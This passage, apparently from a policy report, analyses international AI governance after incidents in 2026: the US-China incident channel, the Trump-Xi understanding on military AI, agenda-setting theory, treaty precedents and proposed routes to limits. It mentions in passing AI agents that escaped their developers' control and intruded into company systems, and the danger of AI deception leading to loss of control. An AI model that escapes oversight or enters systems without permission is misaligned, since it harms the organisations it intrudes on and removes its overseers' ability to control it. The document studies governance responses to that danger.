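Even with good staff, each side would have to reveal some information to be believed. To show that an intrusion was an accident, the American government might have to explain what the agent could do and how it had escaped its developer's control. That would help China understand the danger and perhaps the technology. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how the two sides protect such information. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem in arms inspections, but it is milder here because each government chooses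 what to send.

### The November meeting

In New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the September summit, said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These plans were more specific than anything in the September agreement. But he also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

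Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent was more definite on American television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

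Bessent described the commitment both as having people take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and, more weakly, as not letting any "major military operation" begin without a person. The weaker version would let an officer order an operation and leave machines to choose the individual targets. Whether machines may make that choice was the main issue in the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva that week. The commitment was an understanding between two leaders with no published text, which suited the American preference for voluntary rules. It had a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

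*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The presidents talked about AI, so they kept the promise of a November exchange in a loose sense. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session for officials, an exchange of testing methods, a definition of an incident or a working channel. The governments may have preferred to discuss dangerous models privately. But China announced the first meeting of the Board of Trade, another product of the 2026 summits, which officials held by video on 13 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The silence about AI suggests that officials had made little progress. The presidents expected to meet again in December,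 at the G20 summit in Miami.

This was close to what specialists had predicted. Sisson had expected no breakthrough in November, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it saw the risks. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Whether the incidents caused the agreement

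The United States and China could have started a new dialogue on AI even without the incidents. Their officials had already held a first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry (24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* (2024), a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of a Chinese radio report). In 2026, Trump and Xi were also trying to stabilise relations generally. Their September summit dealt with tariffs and a trade truce as well as AI, and leaders need results to announce from such meetings.

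The incident channel is harder to explain without the incidents. The American government proposed an alert system in the days before the summit, but this was about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so the timing does not show that the idea predated the incidents. An alert system also fits the risk, because an agent that entered an American company's systems by accident could enter a Chinese ministry's next time, and the Chinese government might take it for an attack. Bessent listed uncontrollable agents among the matters the dialogue could cover. Two days before the announcement, all four speakers at the Council had asked for better incident reporting, though the American proposal predated their speeches.

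The incidents probably sped up a dialogue that might have restarted anyway, and probably gave it a practical first task. The claim about the first task would be weaker if the United States had proposed an alert system before July.

The incidents did not make either government more willing to accept limits. Trump and Kratsios rejected global governance as firmly in September as American officials had in February, and the new chip rules came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may have been close to the most that relations allowed. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks, which suggests he might be less willing if the lead shrank.

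Rivalry is also one reason to have a channel, because countries that distrust each other are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The September agreement shows that competing powers can cooperate to avoid a misunderstanding when neither has to give up a system or let the other inspect one.

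## What has put a danger on the agenda, and what has produced a treaty

The AI incidents of summer 2026 helped produce an alert channel between two rival governments within about ten weeks, but they produced no limit on AI. Getting a subject discussed is a different problem from getting a decision on it, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats the two as separate phases of policymaking. Most research on agenda setting is about domestic politics, but much of it also applies to treaties.

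### Ready proposals and influential backers

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of agenda-setting in 1984, in a book about the US federal government. He described three separate "streams", in which policymakers notice a problem, specialists develop proposals, and political conditions change, for example after an election. Major policy change needs all three to meet in a "window of opportunity". Most of these windows close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis's *Multiple streams analysis* (2016).

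Attention can shift quickly, but a workable proposal takes far longer to develop. Specialists circulate drafts, answer objections and cut costs until enough people find the idea feasible and acceptable. Anyone who starts after a crisis will probably finish too late, so the people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs keep a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Policymakers may also be more willing to keep working on a problem if they know a solution exists.

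Several cases since 1946 fit this account. Australia could rescue the test ban in 1996 because the text was finished, the subject was already on the General Assembly's agenda and most governments were in favour. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing could easily take up incident reporting because several people had suggested it and it required little of them. Nobody had a comparably developed proposal to limit frontier AI.

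A treaty, however, needs policy windows to open in several capitals at once, which Kingdon's theory was not meant to explain. For example, the chairman of the talks on a biological weapons protocol issued his compromise text in March 2001, two months after an American administration that might have accepted it left office.

Kingdon's theory is also loose enough to be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited work on the framework, but counted only 334 as applying it. They quote an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the framework's terms without agreeing on definitions. The theory is probably more useful as a checklist for campaigners than for predicting results.

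Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, studied an earlier stage, when campaigners decide which causes to adopt. She argues that new causes succeed only if their supporters win over "hubs", the well-connected organisations at the centre of a network. Her summary on the blog Duck of Minerva compares campaigns to compensate civilians whom armies harm lawfully, to ban autonomous weapons, and to end infant male circumcision. Human rights organisations largely ignored the circumcision campaign, despite a long-standing movement of parents and health workers.

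In her clearest example, the campaign against autonomous weapons, the objectors' standing changed much more than the technology did. The campaign's founders had been calling for a ban since 2004 or 2007 (her accounts differ), with little response. Then Human Rights Watch published a report in 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. In November 2013, governments agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014.

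Hubs consider more than the severity of a problem when they choose causes. In focus groups for *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), practitioners judging particular causes most consistently cited the nature of the issue and relations within the network. In *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), Carpenter traced human rights groups' neglect of the stigma against children born of wartime rape largely to relations between networks, rather than within one.

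Carpenter's theory may help explain why autonomous weapons gained a UN expert group years before existential risk gained even a paragraph in a UN pact. Research institutes had taken up existential risk, but the large humanitarian organisations had not. The theory explains the events of 2026 less well, since France brought loss of control to the Security Council with scientists and company heads as speakers. The autonomous weapons campaign reached the agenda by winning over the hubs, but thirteen years later it still had no mandate for a treaty.

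### What a disaster changes

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it, defining a "potential focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes or reveals harm to a particular place or group and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). He added "potential" because nobody can know in advance whether an event will have much effect.

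Many shocking events do not lead to major policy change. School shootings in the United States repeatedly dominate the news without changing policy much, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that interest groups often try to draw wider attention to an issue or contain it after such an event. For instance, a company might describe an AI intrusion as a faulty test, while campaigners describe it as a first loss of control.

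The AI incidents of 2026 only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and revealed possible future harm, but the public learned of the Australian intrusion about three months after it happened, and nobody appears to have died in any of the incidents. DeLeo and colleagues found that even COVID-19 did not fit the definition, because it unfolded slowly and everywhere, but it still dominated the agenda.

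The Chernobyl accident is a more encouraging precedent. A Soviet nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, and the government was slow to tell its neighbours. That September, states including the United States and the Soviet Union adopted a legally binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The convention directly addressed the failure to notify, and it did not require any government to close a reactor. A convention on AI incidents could require similar notification, though an intrusion at an AI company is easier to hide than a radioactive cloud, and the convention would need a threshold for reporting.

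A disaster that puts a danger on the agenda may still not lead to limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a game-theory model to argue that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not by itself end a race. In the model, a catastrophe hurts both competitors whoever causes it, so expecting more damage does not make being first less attractive.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Being first is worth 30 units to a state, and whoever wins, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that does 100 units of harm to each side. A warning shot then convinces both sides that the harm would be 200 units.

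| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| State that finishes first | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| State that finishes second | 0 − 20 = −20 | 0 − 40 = −40 |
| Advantage of being first | 30 | 30 |
| Racing with an even chance of winning | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 − 40 = −25 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of being first is the same before and after the warning shot, so neither state has a new reason to stop alone. But racing has become much worse than stopping together. On these numbers, a warning shot would make an enforceable agreement more valuable without making cheating less tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* allows that a severe event could change the race if it led governments to impose liability on developers. It also predicts that a warning could speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer.

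### Producers who came to favour limits

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of major powers accepting real limits on a profitable technology. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States and a few other countries soon restricted CFCs in aerosols, while European producers resisted deeper cuts. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but set no limits.

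Two months later, British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. The "ozone hole" had drawn the public's attention, but it was only after the signing that scientists confirmed CFCs were the cause. Governments therefore acted when they had good reason to believe in the risk but no proof of it.

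DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had endorsed international limits in 1986. It faced possible American rules that would not bind its European competitors, and it was well placed to sell substitutes. Historians disagree about which mattered more. The American government had also calculated that the benefit of fewer skin cancers would far exceed the cost of the cuts.

Negotiators designed the protocol to bring in the states that mattered and to make staying out expensive:

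- It took effect once at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.
- Parties restricted trade in CFCs with states that had not joined.
- Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help them. China and India joined soon afterwards.
- The parties can tighten existing limits by a qualified majority, and the result binds even those that voted against.

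Every UN member eventually joined. The rule for entry into force prevented the treaty from taking effect without the main producers, while avoiding the test ban's mistake of naming every state that had to ratify.

AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make most of the leading products. Some of their leaders have also asked for common standards, perhaps for DuPont's reasons. But other gases could replace CFCs in refrigerators, and nobody has shown that a safer kind of AI could replace frontier models at similar cost. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage. If an AI treaty took effect only once countries with two-thirds of computing power had joined, the United States could block it, because it has about three-quarters of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters.

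### Treaties without the main military powers

Supporters of three weapons bans took the opposite approach and went ahead without the states that relied most on the weapons.

| Treaty | Why supporters went elsewhere | How they adopted it | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only restrictions | Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban within about a year | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
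| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | The same convention's parties would not agree to negotiate a ban | Norway led separate talks | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Nuclear disarmament talks had stalled | A conference set up by the General Assembly adopted it by 122 votes to 1 | All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies |

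The Mine Ban Treaty seems to have had the most effect on states outside it. Legal exports of antipersonnel mines nearly stopped, and between 1992 and the early 2020s the United States reportedly used them only once. The treaty does not explain all of this restraint, since the United States had suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Russia laid mines extensively in Ukraine after its full-scale invasion in 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

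Cluster munitions followed a similar pattern. The last American manufacturer stopped production in 2016, partly because political opposition made exports hard to approve, but the United States began sending its existing stocks to Ukraine in 2023. In 2011, states outside the ban also tried to negotiate weaker rules. Many states that had joined the ban refused to agree, because they thought a weaker text would make the weapons respectable again.

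The nuclear ban has had little visible effect on arsenals. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and China has greatly expanded its forces since 2017. Some investors have stopped financing companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2020 the American government privately urged states that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, which suggests it expected the treaty to do it at least some political harm.

Stigma seems to work best on weapons that armies can do without, and it weakens when governments feel threatened. That makes it less promising for AI, which many governments regard as central to their economies and their defence. The landmine treaty removed millions of mines even though the major powers stayed out, because many of the willing states had mines of their own to destroy. Willing states would lack that advantage on frontier AI.

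### The routes proposed for AI safety

Proposals for AI range from a meeting of the full UN General Assembly to engineering work that requires no diplomacy. The first table lists who supports each proposal and where it might fail.

| Route | Main sponsors | Forum | Who could block it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special session | An expert panel convened by former Assembly presidents | General Assembly | A majority that declines to call it | The 1978 special session on disarmament |
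| Red lines | Scientists, former leaders and civil society groups | The UN, a summit or a smaller group | Any participant, under a consensus rule; otherwise a major power can ignore them | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| US-China deal first | The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, among others | Direct talks | Either president, and the US Senate if it is a treaty | SALT I |
| Treaty among willing states | Treaty campaigners; no government yet leads | A separate conference | Nobody, though major powers can stay out | The Mine Ban Treaty |
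| International control body | The same coalition; the expert panel wants a feasibility study | A new agency, perhaps under the UN | The United States or China | The Baruch Plan; more modestly, the IAEA |
| Verification research | Researchers and technical institutes | Laboratories, then an official expert group | Companies and governments that refuse access for trials | The seismic experts who prepared for the test ban |

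The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which convened the expert panel, is an association of the Assembly's former presidents and has no power over it. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, chaired the panel, whose members included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese scholar Lan Xue. The panel's subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. In May 2025 it called for a special session, a global observatory to track progress, a certification system, and consideration of a UN convention and agency, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

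The former presidents' *Bratislava Declaration* (2025) gives AGI one paragraph, after longer passages on Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and the choice of the next Secretary-General. The council was still seeking observer status at the Assembly. A year after the report, Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a presentation to the same council, listed a request by member states for a special session as a matter for discussion. The proposal had respected authors, but no government had yet sponsored it.

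A special session of the UN General Assembly requires the support of a majority of members (97 of 193) or a request from the Security Council. No permanent member of the Council could veto a session backed by a majority. The 1978 session on disarmament agreed on a long programme and reorganised the negotiating bodies, but the sessions in 1982 and 1988 produced no comparable agreement. A session on AI could create a mandate for negotiations by majority vote. It could also produce only more speeches, like the July 2026 Dialogue, so its sponsors would need a draft mandate before it opened.

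Glenn's slides also quote Bengio on resistance inside the UN's scientific panel. Bengio said many members cared more about present harms and inequality, and he expected the panel to mention AI deception but not a loss of control resulting from it. The panel's July report went further than he had predicted. A mandate from governments to study the subject can therefore be useful even when many of the experts have other priorities.

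Maria Ressa presented the most prominent red-lines appeal in September 2025, during the Assembly's opening week. In it, more than 200 well-known people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses or behaviours of AI that all would prohibit. They offered examples but left the final list to governments. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be one such red line, though a narrow one. By late November 2026 governments had not agreed on a general list.

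States accept red lines most easily when they don't want what is prohibited anyway. Few governments, for example, would openly defend letting AI launch nuclear weapons. A red line against AI that can copy or improve itself without people would do more to address loss of control, but companies may want some of those abilities, and states would have to agree on how to test for them. The risk thresholds promised in Seoul in 2024 were an attempt at this, but ministers never finished them.

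Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, argues in a fundraising post that a treaty signed by a hundred countries would not matter without the United States and China. His coalition therefore tries to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to negotiate with Xi. Guerreschi says Xi has repeatedly called for global governance. A limit on frontier AI does require both countries, but Guerreschi treats Trump as the main obstacle even though China's calls for governance have not included an offer to let anyone inspect its models.

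Beijing might also see a limit as similar to the missile freeze that Moscow rejected in 1964. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under a limit, either China would have to accept that gap or the United States would have to let it close. By November 2026, meetings between the American and Chinese presidents had produced nothing comparable to SALT I.

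Finke considers another obstacle, which is how a limit would end. He imagines NATO members and China capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Governments that expect large benefits from AI may refuse a cap they cannot leave, but they would be more likely to leave early if the exit clause were vague. None of the arms and environmental agreements he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when to relax the cap, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

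He suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest-built large AI data centre so far took about that long. The remaining parties could then respond before an outsider caught up. A cap on computing power would only slow progress, since better training methods and data would still improve models.

Willing states could start sooner. Glenn's slides mention a draft UN treaty by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several earlier proposals before recommending a conditional treaty. A treaty among willing states would not bind the main developers at first. But its members could borrow the Montreal Protocol's trade rule and refuse to buy AI services from companies that did not meet the treaty's standards. The Netherlands and Japan also make equipment that advanced chip factories need. Using that leverage against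 Washington or Beijing would be risky, because most of the likely members depend on one or the other for trade or defence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains sample treaty language for governments that want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The draft leaves many technical details for later, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection arrangements to each country and the IAEA. In Kingdon's terms, the draft belongs to the policy stream. It could save time in a crisis, even if no government would sign it now.

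A control body on the Baruch model would go furthest, by placing the most dangerous work under international authority. Guerreschi lists several well-known supporters, including Bengio, who called the idea "an important avenue to explore", but his descriptions of two others show only that they referred to the plan as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records criticisms of the looser idea of an "IAEA for AI", including that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that governments do not share a view of its risks as they did after Hiroshima. The second criticism overstates the contrast with 1945, since shared horror did not produce agreement on the original Baruch Plan.

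Technical work on verification needs the least permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system, take it as a warning and restrict large training runs. They would almost immediately need ways to check each other's compliance. Finke cites researchers who have proposed hardware that would let each party halt work in the others' data centres by withholding a digital key.

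Such preparation helped with the test ban. In 1976 an expert group in Geneva began working on how countries could share seismic data, and it ran international trials long before governments were ready to negotiate a complete ban. Diplomats in the 1990s could therefore draw on a tested system. Twenty years is a long time in AI, however, and the seismologists' work did not itself make governments willing to negotiate.

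### The case against arms control for AI

Some specialists think every route to a conventional treaty is mistaken. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe return to their idea of an arms-control "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and inspections would expose too much. They call efforts to control AI itself "doomed to fail" and reject an "IAEA for AI" for the same reason.

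They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly distinct, for example through separate hardware, isolated networks or digital watermarks. Companies might join to gain government contracts and avoid losing markets. The separation could make weapons easier to observe and later agreements easier to reach. But it would do little about a civilian model that escapes control or helps someone make a pathogen, because civilian models would still be permitted.

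Their argument is strongest against treaties that restrict military AI but not civilian AI. A cap on all large training runs would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report used the same logic when it proposed that any uranium mine under national control would be a violation. Inspectors could concentrate on chips and data centres, which are harder to hide than software, but they would still have to find out what the machines were doing. The cap would also restrict useful civilian work.

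*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a second reply, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence if they feared losing control of it. Its evidence includes the Bletchley declaration and the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These steps show concern, but none limited a country's own AI, and by 2025 the AI summits had turned towards growth.

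Specialists also disagree about how much AI would change the balance of power. James Fearon, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, doubts that even AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If governments believed him, they would have less to gain from cheating and less to fear from a rival's lead, so a deal might survive with weaker detection. Sarah Kreps, also in that collection, argues that a long, uncertain approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one, which would be a reason not to slow down. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety.

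### What to call the danger

How sponsors describe AI affects which ministries and UN bodies deal with it and which remedies seem reasonable. Calling it an existential risk is the most direct way to justify costly limits. It can also attract public support. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But officials disagree about whether this language helps, and Bengio's account of the UN panel suggests that some experts dismiss dangers they consider hypothetical.

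National security gets the attention of presidents and the Security Council, and campaigners often assume that framing a danger as a security threat helps their cause. Duygulu Elcim (2015) warns in *The Effects of Using Security Frames on Global Agenda Setting* that few researchers had examined this assumption. The framing may backfire for AI, because a government that hears AI could decide the next war has a reason to build it faster. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises leading states not to oversell AI's military potential. The UN's AI panel and Dialogue also have no mandate for military uses, so a purely military framing would put AI outside their remit.

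Developing countries have the votes to create UN bodies, and promises of access and training give them a reason to use those votes for AI. The American government has shown little interest in that approach, but it was willing to discuss accidents with China. Incident prevention has produced the only US-China agreement of 2026 that names a specific AI danger, and Chernobyl suggests that a focus on accidents could also lead to a binding treaty.

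Incident prevention is therefore the most promising basis for a first agreement between the major powers, but it deals mainly with accidents people can notice and correct. Anyone who expects the first serious loss of control to be irreversible needs to argue for limits before it happens, which is hard to do without invoking existential risk. Sponsors can use different arguments in different forums, but they would have to keep a reporting scheme from becoming a reason to postpone limits.

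The routes also differ in what they could realistically deliver:

| Route | Attention | Mandate | Text | Major-power participation | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special session | Yes, worldwide | Yes, by majority vote | A declaration; a treaty only after further talks | Attendance, but perhaps no commitment | Consent to limits |
| Red lines | Yes | Possibly | A short statement, or a narrow treaty | Likely only for things they do not want to do | Proof of compliance |
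| US-China deal first | Yes | For the two governments' officials | A short agreement | Yes, from both | Other countries' consent, or survival after a change of leader |
| Treaty among willing states | Yes, with a strong campaign | Yes, among themselves | A full treaty | Unlikely at first | Direct limits on the main developers |
| International control body | Some | Only if both major powers agree | A detailed treaty, after long talks | Only if both accept close inspection | The trust it would need to begin |
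| Verification research | Little | No | Tested methods for a later treaty | Possibly through technical experts | A political decision to use it |
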